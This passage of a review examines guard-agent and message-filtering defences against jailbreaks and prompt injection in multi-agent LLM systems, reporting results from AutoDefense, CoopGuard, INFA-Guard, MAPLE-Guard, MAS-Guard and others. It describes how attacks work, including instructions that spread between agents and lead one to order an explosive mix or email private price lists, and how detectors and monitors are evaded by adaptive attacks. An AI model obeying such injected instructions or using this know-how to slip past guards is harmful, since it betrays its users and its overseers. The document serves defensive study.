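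Wit and Pang (2025) repeated the experiment in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, with GPT-3.5 as both the protected model and the guards. They used the original jailbreak and two others, BetterDan and JB, with 390 answers for each. GPT-4.1 labelled every answer as harmful or harmless. Without any defence, the original jailbreak succeeded 48.72% of the time, BetterDan 29.74% and JB 55.13%.

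Their labels run opposite to those in *AutoDefense*. Wit and Pang call a harmless answer a "positive", so their false positives are harmful answers that the guards let through, and their false negatives are harmless answers that the guards blocked. In plain terms, the counts are:

| Jailbreak | Guards | Harmful answers let through | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterDan | 1 | 5 of 116 | 200 of 274 |
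| BetterDan | 2 | 29 of 116 | 26 of 274 |
| BetterDan | 3 | 31 of 116 | 3 of 274 |
| JB | 1 | 6 of 215 | 110 of 175 |
| JB | 2 | 82 of 215 | 40 of 175 |
| JB | 3 | 139 of 215 | 19 of 175 |
| Original | 1 | 5 of 190 | 27 of 200 |
| Original | 2 | 36 of 190 | 7 of 200 |
| Original | 3 | 41 of 190 | 2 of 200 |

Across the three jailbreaks, a single guard let through 16 of 521 harmful answers, while a team of three let through 211. The single guard blocked 337 of 649 harmless answers, and the team blocked 24.

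In their abstract, Wit and Pang write that multi-agent systems "enhance resistance to jailbreaks, especially by reducing false negatives". The paper uses "false negatives" for harmless answers that are blocked, though most readers will take the phrase to mean missed attacks. The counts support greater resistance only in comparison with no defence. Against JB, three guards reduced attack success from 55% to 36%, whereas one guard reduced it to under 2%.

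Wit and Pang acknowledge later in the paper that more guards let more harmful answers through, which they call arguably the most serious kind of error. Using scores that combine both kinds of error, they favour one guard against the original jailbreak, two against JB and three against BetterDan. They also point out that this is hard to apply, because a real system has to handle many kinds of input with one set-up.

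Wit and Pang hypothesise that dividing the task may make the guards lose sight of the overall context. JB gets the protected model to reply twice, once normally and once as a character with no rules. Many of the answers therefore contain a refusal followed by compliance, and the guards often treated the refusal as evidence that the whole answer was acceptable. Wit and Pang illustrate their hypothesis with examples but do not test it.

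The guards' explanations suggest a related problem. In one case, the judge in the three-guard team accepted an answer after repeating the intention analyser's view that it was educational. A single guard has to assess the text itself, but a judge in a team starts from another guard's description and may never correct it if it is too charitable. When each guard builds on the previous one's work, the team has fewer independent checks than it has guards.

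The comparison between one guard and several is not quite fair, because Wit and Pang's single guard gave its verdict without AutoDefense's reasoning steps. Moving from one guard to two therefore changed the instructions as well as the number of guards. The comparison between two and three guards does not have this problem, and the number of harmful answers let through still rose, from 147 to 211. AutoDefense's results for GPT-3.5, where the single guard did use the reasoning steps, suggest the same trend.

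The very high false-block rates for one guard also need careful interpretation, because all the "harmless" answers in the reproduction were replies to failed jailbreak attempts. Many were presumably refusals, and replacing one refusal with another harms nobody. Zeng and colleagues' figure for ordinary requests, a fall from 4.44% to 0.96%, is better evidence of what honest users would gain from a larger team.

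Some of the guards' apparent mistakes may be labelling errors by GPT-4.1. It labelled as harmful an answer that only named programming languages common in malware, and as harmless an answer that listed pornography sites. Another labelling model might have given quite different totals. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five models judged the same 6,840 jailbreak attempts, and the share labelled harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5% depending on the model.

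Bad labels cannot explain the trend, however, because one, two and three guards all judged the same 1,170 answers. The filter became more lenient with each added guard. One guard let through 328 answers, two let through 723 and three let through 836.

### Later guard teams

Newer designs let the guards examine more than the finished answer. In *AegisLLM* (2025), Cai, Shabihi and colleagues describe a team that checks both the request and the answer. An orchestrator sends suspicious requests to a deflector, which refuses them, and sends the rest to a responder, which answers them. An evaluator then checks the result and can return the case to the orchestrator for another decision. The researchers also use software that rewrites the guards' instructions, tests the new versions on labelled examples and keeps those that work best.

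They tested the team with Llama-3-8B, using StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how harmful a model's answers to jailbreaks are, and PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful:

| Defence for Llama-3-8B | StrongREJECT score (lower is better) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 7.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.039 | 13.9% |
| AegisLLM | 0.038 | 7.9% |
| Checking the answer with another copy of the model | 0.030 | 46.0% |
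| Safety reminder in the prompt | 0.015 | 55.7% |

AegisLLM halved the harm score and refused hardly any more harmless prompts than the unprotected model. It stopped attacks about as well as Llama Guard 3, a single trained classifier, while refusing a little over half as many harmless prompts. AegisLLM's team had better results than AutoDefense's, but the software had tuned its guards' instructions on samples from the same two benchmarks. The table also doesn't include a version of AegisLLM with one guard, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using a team and how much from tuning the instructions.

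Given a few examples, the system can also adapt to strong attacks. Cai and colleagues picked the 15 attacks that worked best on the unprotected model and showed the system five examples of each of five attacks. It then refused 60.7% of the full set. With examples of all 15, it refused 73.0%, and false refusals rose from 8.7% to 10.3%.

Guards can also learn from attacks after deployment. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes the Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard (MAAG), which is modelled on the immune system and keeps a memory of earlier prompts. When a new prompt arrives, MAAG compares the internal activity the prompt causes in the protected model with records of past attacks and harmless prompts. One agent then drafts a reply, a second checks whether answering or refusing was right, and the system stores the outcome for next time.

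The abstract gives a detection accuracy of 98%, but the averages in the results table run from 74% to 94% across five models. These are too high because they average the detection rate with the F1 score; the detection rates alone average between 70% and 93%. On two of the models, the system caught only 19% of harmful requests in Zulu. The table covers only attacks, so it contains no false-block rate, though Leng and colleagues report few false alarms on three other benchmarks.

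They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. With Llama-2-7B as the protected model, detection averaged 70% with the full system, 71% without the memory comparison and 50% without the two agents. Replacing the agents' model, GPT-4o mini, with the stronger GPT-4 raised detection to 78% even without the memory comparison, so in this test a stronger model helped more than the memory comparison did. The memory did help when the system faced ten rounds of attacks and could store what it learned from each. The paper reports that the system adds around 10 seconds to each query.

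AutoDefense judges each answer by itself and so ignores signs that a user has been trying one jailbreak after another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoopGuard*, built a team that tracks suspicion over a whole conversation. In simplified form:

*suspicion after t requests = σ(s₁λᵗ⁻¹ + s₂λᵗ⁻² + … + sₜ)*

Here *s* is how suspicious each request looks, λ makes older requests count for less, and σ keeps the total within a fixed range. One agent stalls a suspicious user with vague replies, another writes decoys that seem helpful but aren't, and a third records evidence. A system agent combines their work and decides how to respond. A closely related paper, *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), limits the system agent to five actions: monitor, delay, misdirect, refuse or escalate.

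Li and colleagues compared CoopGuard with five other defences on three protected models. These are the success rates for attacks over several turns:

| Protected model | CoopGuard | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0% | 6.8% |

The abstract gives a 78.9% reduction relative to the best existing defences, but the relative reductions in this table are 63%, 7% and 12%. The best alternatives either told the model to put safety ahead of its other goals or added a safety reminder, without using guard agents. The difference for Gemini is within the reported margin of error. There are no rates for the unprotected models, so it is unclear how many attacks they would have refused anyway.

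Decoys are also risky for honest users. If CoopGuard wrongly flags an employee who asks for a supplier comparison, the employee may receive a plausible but useless answer without realising it, whereas a refusal would be obvious. Li and colleagues tested the effect on ordinary conversations and found a small loss of quality, including a 0.8-point drop in the completeness score on all three models. They did not measure how often CoopGuard misleads honest users.

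Researchers have also tested guard teams on embodied agents, which control a physical or simulated body. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) ranks MADRA, a team of guards that deliberate with one another before they decide, second at detecting attacks.

Most of the evidence on guard teams comes from old models. In the jailbreak tests of AutoDefense, AegisLLM and MAAG, the protected models all dated from 2024 or earlier. The protected models in CoopGuard's tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, but its guards ran on GPT-4. None of the four systems was tested with the leading models of late 2026, which may be better guards and are harder to jailbreak.

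### Deciding whether extra guards earn their cost

A comparison with no defence at all makes any team look good, so the useful comparison is with one guard that runs on the same model and uses the same reasoning steps. If the team lets more attacks through but blocks fewer harmless answers, the choice depends on how much worse a successful attack is than a false block. The two set-ups are equally good when one successful attack does as much damage as this number of false blocks:

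*break-even = (fall in false-block rate ÷ rise in attack success rate) × (harmless requests ÷ attacks)*

In AutoDefense, going from one GPT-3.5 guard to three lowered the false-block rate by 3.48 percentage points but raised attack success by 6.51 points. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks, three guards would let through six or seven more attacks but block about 3,500 fewer harmless answers. Three guards are therefore better only if letting an attack through does less than about 530 times the harm of blocking a harmless answer. That could be true for a system that summarises news, but probably not for one that sends out invoices. If 10,000 of the requests are attacks, the threshold falls to about five times, and one guard is almost certainly the better choice.

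With LLaMA-2-7b, by contrast, three guards stopped more attacks than one. But with 100 attacks in 100,000 requests, each additional attack stopped would mean about 2,600 false blocks, which few organisations would accept.

Even when a team stops more attacks and wrongly blocks fewer answers, as with LLaMA-2-13b, it takes more time and computing. Two extra guards added 4.14 seconds per answer. Over 100,000 answers, that is about 115 hours on an H100, if ordinary answers take as long to vet as those in the timing test. If those answers included the same 100 attacks, the extra guards would stop one or two more attacks and avoid about 2,500 false blocks, so most of the benefit would come from fewer interruptions.

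A developer can also make a single guard stricter or more lenient by rewording its instructions. In Phute and colleagues' tests, even the order of the prompt had a large effect on false blocks. A team is therefore worth using only if it stops more attacks than a single guard adjusted to the same false-block rate. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Wit and Pang made that comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether better wording would work as well as adding two guards.

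The money spent on a team of guard agents might instead buy a better model or a trained classifier. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classes AutoDefense among the defences that need several rounds of model calls for each potentially harmful prompt. In its comparison of automated judges, a multi-agent judge matched human judgements most closely, but Llama Guard was 47 times faster and used one-eighteenth as many tokens.

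More elaborate guards do not always produce fewer false blocks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes an agent-based defence with an overall F1 score of 0.958, while every alternative in its test scored below 0.835. However, the defence wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4.

The purchasing department would find it hard to justify running three guards on every reply. It could start with one guard that reasons in steps and reserve the team of three for invoices and payment requests, where a mistake costs more and a few seconds' delay matters less. Before paying for the team, it should test both set-ups on its own past invoices and a collection of fakes. If one guard catches the same fakes and blocks no more genuine invoices, the department does not need the other two.

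## Guarding the messages that agents send each other

AutoDefense would check the purchasing system's final reply, but by then the system's agents have exchanged several messages and may have acted on them. If text on a supplier's page gets the web reader to pass on an instruction, the coder receives it from another agent in the system, with no sign that an outsider wrote it.

### How an instruction spreads

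Whether an infectious attack grows or dies out depends on how many others each compromised agent converts on average. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, *R*:

*R = agents that each compromised agent messages × chance that a message converts its reader*

A defence can stop an attack from growing without blocking every malicious message. If each compromised agent messages five others and 30% of the messages compromise their recipient, *R* is 1.5. Starting from one compromised agent, the tenth step adds about 58 new ones. If a defence halves the chance to 15%, *R* falls to 0.75 and the attack compromises four agents on average, including the first, because the average total is 1 ÷ (1 − *R*) when *R* is below 1.

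This count assumes that the attack still has many agents left to reach. The purchasing system has only four agents, so it matters more whether the instruction reaches the one that can send email. If the web reader has a 30% chance of converting the coder, and the coder has the same chance of converting the reporter, the instruction reaches the reporter 9% of the time, and every extra message gives it another chance.

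Two 2024 papers demonstrated this kind of spread in the laboratory. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues reported that a single image could jailbreak a million agents "exponentially fast". If agents talk in pairs, the number compromised can at most double each round, so reaching a million takes at least 20 rounds. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed that text prompts can also spread by copying themselves from agent to agent. Later researchers described the *Agent Smith* environment as abstract and unrealistic.

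OpenAI has since found such attacks against much newer models. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press account, the company discovered "self-replicating prompt injections" in June 2026 while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks. An automated attacker called GPT-Red aimed to make a model repeat the injection where others could read it. In the simplest case, an email led an assistant to copy the whole email into its reply. Other attacks spread through files and Slack messages. The email and file attacks worked on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack on GPT-5.5.

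These examples show that the attack is possible, but they do not give a rate of spread. OpenAI reported no cases outside its training environments. The headline of a Chinese financial news story, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词*, suggests that the models may have secretly planted such prompts all over the internet, which goes well beyond what OpenAI found.

OpenAI now trains its models to resist self-replicating prompt injections. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that outside commentators also advise companies to limit which agents can write to shared places or send messages out. This lowers the other factor in *R*, the number of agents each infected agent can reach, regardless of what the attacker writes.

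### Preparing each agent

The easiest defence is to warn the agents. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. One managed the project, another controlled a robot, and the other five did jobs such as reading papers and analysing data. After the agents had started work, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of these five. The attack counted as successful if an agent told the robot to mix chemicals that would explode.

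They compared two ways to prepare agents. One was a safety instruction telling each agent to watch for jailbreaks. The other, which the paper calls a vaccine, was a planted false memory of having received a malicious request on a different subject and handled it safely. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns the others.

To measure the cost, the researchers gave agents six harmless but unusual instructions and counted how often they complied. These are the averages for five OpenAI models, the newest from August 2024:

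| Preparation | Attack success | Harmless unusual instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 87.1% |
| Passive safety instruction | 12.8% | 52.3% |
| Active safety instruction | 12.2% | 60.7% |
| Passive planted memory | 16.7% | 87.5% |
| Active planted memory | 10.0% | 87.6% |

The active planted memory had the lowest attack success rate, but only four fewer attacks succeeded than with the active instruction, out of 180 simulations each. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the difference in cooperation is far too large for that. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, either safety instruction stopped all 36 attacks, so a test that counted only explosions would have rated it a perfect defence. But the share of harmless instructions followed fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive version and 16.7% with the active one.

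The same defence did not work for every model. Passive planted memories did not help GPT-4o mini, which caused an explosion in half the simulations with or without them. With GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded more often with a safety instruction than without one, though 36 simulations are too few to be sure that the instruction caused the increase.

Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that following an odd request is only a rough measure of teamwork. They also tested just 12 fairly simple attack prompts in one imaginary laboratory. Planted memories still look worth trying because they take almost no effort to add. The purchasing department could give the reporter a memory of refusing to send a file to a stranger, then check that it still sends unusual but legitimate reports.

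### Signing and cleaning messages

Another option is to check messages as they pass between agents. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and attacked it in 14 ways, with 50 prompts for each. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. They ran the system on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three success rates.

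One defence was a digital signature on every message. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the receiver checks that code before reading. If someone alters the message or pretends to be another agent, the check fails. Each message also carries a provenance record, which lists the agent and task it came from and everyone who contributed to it.

They also put a filter at every agent's boundary. It checks that a message has the expected format, limits its length, and uses a small classifier to look for instructions in what should be data. Each defence had its largest effect on a different kind of attack:

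| Set-up | Injection through tool outputs | Injection between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' own safety instructions only | 43% | 31% |
| With signed messages | 43% | 2.8% |
| With boundary filters | 9.5% | 31% |
| With both, plus limits on tools and a traffic monitor | 4.6% | 1.2% |

Paul and Nandy explain the surprisingly good figure for signing by saying that injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature. That is true of a message that an outsider slips into the channel. But if the web reader is tricked by the doctored page into writing a malicious summary, it signs that summary with its own key, and the signature is valid. The signature proves who sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the sender was still following its owner's wishes.

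The reported average success rate of 2.8% also looks too low. The paper credits signing with preventing three of the four attacks between agents. The fourth, in which one agent sends so much text that another loses track of its instructions, originally succeeded 28% of the time. Even if signing had cut the other three to zero, leaving the fourth at 28% would give an average of 7%. The result may therefore depend on how the researchers inserted the attacks, and signing should not be expected to give the same protection when a properly authorised agent is compromised.

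The combined result has a similar problem. Paul and Nandy report that all their defences together reduced attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the four groups of attacks by the number of methods in each gives a similar starting rate, about 31.1%, but a final rate of 3.2%, though the reduction is large either way.

Signing added 3 milliseconds per message and filtering added 12, which together made up about 5% of the running time of a 15-message task. False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. The filter's classifier wrongly blocks 2.3% of harmless messages. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 29% of harmless 15-message tasks would trigger at least one false alarm. The researchers wrote all the attacks themselves. They revised failed prompts until the prompts got past the agents' safety instructions, but did not do the same for the new defences.

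### When a report seems safer than its source

Using a sub-agent, an agent that handles part of another's task, can reduce the danger from outside text. If the web reader opens the suppliers' pages and returns only names and prices, the coder never sees the pages. Anthropic recommends this kind of separation but warns that it can backfire when the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than the raw material because the report came from inside the system. The main agent then trusts an attacker's sentence more when the web reader repeats it than it would have on the original page.

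A signature could make this worse if developers assume that signed messages are safe. The provenance record is more useful. If it shows that the web reader's summary came from a supplier's page, the coder's software can treat the summary as no more trustworthy than the page. The FLOWSH sandbox applies the same rule to files and commands.

The department could also limit the web reader's messages to supplier names from an approved list, prices, currencies and dates. A field that accepts only a number cannot hold an instruction to email the price list. If the coder needs a free-text note about delivery terms, that field should go through the strictest filter, because it is the easiest place for an attacker to insert an instruction.

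### Finding the compromised agents

The traffic monitor in Paul and Nandy's system is a guard agent with a map of which agents should message which others. It flags unexpected recipients, volumes or sequences. On its own, it reduced attacks that manipulate the coordinator from 28% to 4.5%.

G-Safeguard (2025) learns such patterns from examples. It treats agents as points in a network and their messages as links, and trains a graph neural network, a model that judges each point partly by its neighbours, to identify attackers so that their links can be cut. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *INFA-GUARD* that this overlooks agents that began honestly but now repeat what an attacker told them. In one experiment, attackers acted for only one round. When the defence dealt only with the attackers, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks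 than when it also dealt with the agents they had infected.

INFA-Guard therefore estimates two probabilities for each agent, that it is an attacker and that an attacker has infected it. It compares the agent's latest message with its previous one and with its average so far, since a sudden change of position is a sign of infection. It also uses the fact that an agent in a closed team can catch an infection only from a neighbour. During training, the model pays this penalty for each agent:

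*penalty = P(infected) × (1 − highest P(attacker) among neighbours)² × (1 − highest P(infected) among neighbours)²*

If the model gives an agent an 80% chance of infection but gives its neighbours at most a 10% chance of being either attackers or infected, the penalty is about 0.52. If one neighbour has a 90% chance of being an attacker, the penalty drops below 0.01 because the infection now has a plausible source.

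INFA-Guard replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of an agent that seems honest. An infected agent stays in the team and can recover, while a language model removes malicious content from its reply.

Zhou and colleagues tested five kinds of attack. In three of them, attackers tried to spread wrong answers to quiz or mathematics questions. The other two planted instructions in tools or false material in memory. Attack success here means the share of agents that gave a wrong or malicious response after three rounds, so it is not comparable with the share of whole attacks that succeed. With GPT-4o mini, the results were:

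| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Wrong answers, general knowledge | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Wrong answers, mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Instructions in tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| False material in memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

Averaged across the two models tested, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B, INFA-Guard reduced attack success from about 43% to 10%. The 33% reduction given in the abstract is therefore in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 76%. G-Safeguard, an older method, achieved most of the same benefit, lowering the average to 16% in tests run by the INFA-Guard team. Another system, AgentSafe, was better than INFA-Guard at stopping tool attacks on Qwen, with 0.3% succeeding compared with 3.7%.

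The attacks spread gradually. In an undefended team of 20 agents, the share giving bad responses rose from 15.1% after one round to 20.9% after three. INFA-Guard held the share at about 9%, both in that team and, without further training, in a team of 50.

However, INFA-Guard has to observe at least one round of messages before it can flag any agent. That may be soon enough in a long debate over a quiz question, but the reporter may have emailed the price list by then.

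A later test raises more serious doubts, because both systems reduced damage with one model but not with another. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapted them to teams whose agents keep memories between tasks. With Qwen3.5-122B, one type of memory attack did damage in 51.4% of responses without a defence, 8.5% with G-Safeguard and 8.2% with INFA-Guard. With Google's gemma-4-31B, the damage rate was 75.1% without a defence and about 78% with either system. Neither system was designed for stored memories, but unfair adaptation by a rival is unlikely to explain the poor results, since Yijin Zhou is a lead author of both the INFA-Guard and MAPLE-Guard papers. Anyone considering these systems should test them on the model they plan to use.

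### Checking text at every handoff

Guards can also stand at every point where text enters or moves within the system. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, put six gates between the user, the planning agent, its workers, their tools, their memory and the agent that writes the final answer. Each gate compares every sentence with a list of 20 phrases typical of attacks:

*risk = highest similarity between any sentence in the text and any phrase on the list*

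The similarity comes from a small program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A gate blocks the text if the risk is 0.60 or more. It passes on only the first two sentences if the risk is between 0.42 and 0.60, and everything if the risk is below 0.42. A gate takes about 5 milliseconds and needs no language model, although the complete system also uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check each surviving worker's output five times.

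The researchers used 30 questions in each test and counted an attack as successful if a harmless marker word appeared in the final answer. For attack instructions placed directly in the user's message, the success rate fell from 80% to 3% on Qwen3-4B and from 77% to 10% on Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models. On GPT-5 it fell from 33% to 17%, or from ten attacks to five, which could be chance. In a separate run with the same settings, only two attacks on GPT-5 succeeded.

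Most of that protection came from the gate on the user's message, not from guarding messages between agents. When Hossain and colleagues removed that gate, attack success returned to 73% on Qwen and 77% on Llama. Removing any of the other gates made no difference on either model. Those gates matter for attacks that arrive later, but the tests provide little evidence of how much. ChannelGuard stopped all 30 attacks hidden in tool outputs on each of five models, but only two of those 150 attacks would have succeeded without it, both on Qwen. In an attack that pushed the workers towards the same answer, successes fell from two to none on Qwen and stayed at two on Llama.

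The gates barely reduced the success of reworded attacks. On Qwen, the success rate was 63% without ChannelGuard and 60% with it, and on Llama and GPT-5 it did not change. This weakness matters particularly for infectious attacks, because the agents in the chemistry laboratory usually passed on malicious instructions in their own words, and a phrase list that catches the original may miss the next agent's version.

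The gates seem to interfere little with ordinary work. Accuracy on 30 mathematics problems did not change, and the gates wrongly blocked no clean inputs on the two open models and one in 30 on GPT-5. But even where they blocked zero in 30, the true rate of wrongful blocks could be as high as about 10%.

ChannelGuard's records of what stopped each attack may be more useful than its phrase list. None of the 90 tool and memory attacks on the unprotected GPT-5 system succeeded, but Microsoft's cloud filter stopped 54 of them and the model handled the other 36. The system's own software stopped none, so a company that moved to another provider could lose the filter without noticing. Hossain and colleagues call this "borrowed safety".

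### Guarding shared memory

Agents can pass messages indirectly, through stored memory. The web reader might save a note that a certain supplier's instructions are always reliable, and the coder might retrieve it a month later. Chu's survey of 116 papers, which runs to April 2026, found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting across sessions like this. Xiong and colleagues built MAPLE-Guard to check memories when an agent writes or retrieves one, when a private memory becomes shared, and when another agent tries to use it.

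MAPLE-Guard scores each memory on eight warning signs, such as an outside source, a claim that someone has already verified it, or wording that tells the reader which answer to choose. It then adds them up:

*risk = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈*

Each *r* is the strength of a warning sign and each *w* is its weight. The two signs based on where a memory came from and how it travelled have 44% of the total weight, so an innocent-looking note from a doubtful source can still get a high risk score. MAPLE-Guard blocks the sharing of a memory at a risk of 0.34 but blocks its retrieval only at 0.48, because a shared memory can mislead more agents.

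The researchers used teams of eight agents, three of them attackers, and five published types of attack that did not target the guard. They measured damage as the share of honest agents' final responses in which the agent had retrieved a poisoned memory and failed the task:

| Task and attack | Qwen3.5-122B, no defence | Qwen3.5-122B, MAPLE-Guard | gemma-4-31B, no defence | gemma-4-31B, MAPLE-Guard |
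|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, poisoned memory | 51.4% | 0.3% | 75.1% | 5.8% |
| Questions about long histories, poisoned memory | 38.2% | 0.9% | 67.8% | 0.7% |
| Choosing actions in apps, poisoned memory | 34.7% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Common-sense questions, prompt injection | 37.7% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 21.8% |
| Using tools, tool attack | 20.6% | 4.9% | 84.4% | 56.1% |

These reductions partly reflect how the damage rate is calculated, since it counts a failure even if the poisoned memory did not cause it. On questions about long histories, gemma completed 38.2% of tasks under attack, compared with 34.2% in a separate test with no attack. The attack therefore did no obvious harm, yet the damage rate was 67.8%. MAPLE-Guard lowered the damage rate to 0.7% by keeping the poisoned memories away from the agents, but task completion rose only to 42.3%. The benefit was much clearer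 when gemma chose actions in apps, where completion rose from 24.1% to 95.3%.

Checking memories only on retrieval was not enough. In a separate test of app actions with gemma, damage was 21.6% with the retrieval check alone and 0.1% with all four checks. The researchers also removed one check at a time in the long-history test with Qwen. Removing the check on sharing raised damage the most, from 0.9% to 14.5%.

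But MAPLE-Guard had information that a real system might not get. After each task, it received feedback from the benchmark on whether the answer was correct, and it lowered the trust it assigned to memories that had contributed to a wrong answer. Without this feedback, damage in the app test rose from 0.1% to 16.3%, and completion fell from 88.4% to 67.7%. The purchasing department may not find out for weeks, if ever, that a price was wrong. In the common-sense test, some of the software's risk information was also based on which agents were the attackers.

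MAPLE-Guard was also weak in larger teams, reducing damage only from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50. When there was no attack, task completion changed by between −1.5 and +7 percentage points, so the checks did not noticeably hinder normal work.

### Checking roles as well as text

A message can be harmful without looking like an attack. "Send the full price list to the address below" is a normal request to the reporter from the manager agent, but not from the web reader. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each agent a charter that describes its job, what it may send and receive, and which abilities it may use. Fixed rules check the routes and message formats, and a language model checks whether the content fits the charter.

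MAS-Guard also puts guards inside each agent whose software allows it. They look for injected instructions in the user's messages and in tool outputs, and check that the user's request supports any action that changes something. A guard can allow an event, ask the agent to reconsider, ask a person to confirm, or block it. When guards reach different decisions, MAS-Guard applies the strictest one. All the language-model guards run on Gemma-4-26B, whichever model the agents use.

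The researchers tested three 2026 models on six benchmarks, with 6,615 attacks in total. Overall attack success fell from 27.1% to 4.8% on GPT-5.6-Terra, from about 31% to 4.2% on Muse-Glimmer-30B, and from about 31% to 8.8% on Grok-4.3. These are relative reductions of 71.5% to 86.3%.

More than half of the reduction on GPT-5.6-Terra came from one benchmark, OverThink, in which an attacker makes a single agent waste effort on a pointless puzzle. Its success rate fell from 34.5% to zero, and it supplied 35% of all the attacks. Counting only the four multi-agent benchmarks, attack success fell from about 14% to 5%, a relative reduction of 64%. That is the better estimate for a team like the purchasing system. On three of these benchmarks, the researchers also tested parts of the defence separately:

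| Benchmark | No defence | Guards inside agents only | Content checks against charters only | Full MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena (instructions that spread between agents) | 24.0% | 23.8% | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| AgentLeak (private data) | 23.1% | 10.2% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| TAMAS (compromised and colluding agents) | 7.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

On the fourth, OmniLeak, GPT-5.6-Terra hardly ever leaked data, even without a defence. On ACIArena, the guards inside the agents made almost no difference to attack success, whereas checking content against the charters halved it. A guard inside the coder can detect an injected instruction in a tool's output, but it may not detect that the web reader should not be giving the coder that task.

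By themselves, the fixed rules on routes, formats and abilities only reduced overall attack success from 27.1% to 26.4%, probably because most attacks used routes the agents needed for their work. Such rules are still worth having, since they add little overhead.

Kachuee and colleagues required that performance on ordinary tasks stay within the margin of error of the unprotected system, and MAS-Guard met this standard overall on all three models. The ACIArena test included only 99 harmless tasks, so it could have missed a moderate drop in performance. The researchers did not measure whether agents could still finish legitimate work during an attack. FIDES, which keeps untrusted text away from the planning agent, had lower attack success than MAS-Guard on two of the multi-agent benchmarks, at 1.2% on ACIArena and zero on AgentLeak. But it completed too few ordinary tasks overall to meet the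 standard.

MAS-Guard's charters also had an advantage in these tests, because a language model wrote them using each benchmark's documentation and sample tasks, although not the tasks in the final test. A company would have to write charters for its own work and keep them up to date. For the purchasing department, the rule "the reporter may email price information to suppliers" would be too broad, because it would let the reporter send them the whole price list.

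## Testing against attackers who adapt, and combining defences

The 6,615 attacks on MAS-Guard came from existing benchmarks, but a real attacker, such as the supplier behind the doctored page, can revise a failed attack. A low success rate on a fixed list of attacks mainly shows that the defence works against those attacks, and its developers may have used the same list to build it.

Fixed attacks are even less informative on new models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, covering 7,826 harmful goals. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies. If a developer tested a new filter on one of these models using only fixed disguises, nearly all the attacks would fail even if the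 filter did nothing.

### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They used automated attacks that adjusted to each defence, and for some defences they also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. Original evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero, but in the retest most of the rates were above 90%.

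Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request after the outside material. Three train the model on known attacks, and four are separate detectors that screen text. The last two rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time on a dummy task and checks whether the agent takes the same actions.

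| Type of defence | Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 15–28% | 90–94% |
| Secret test | MELON | 0% | 89% |

The figures for the detectors and MELON come from agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adaptive attacks also beat RPO, an optimised safety prompt, 96% to 98% of the time, and Circuit Breakers, a training method, every time. The other two defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel, failed in every case tested. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks, while the other ten were tested against prompt injection.

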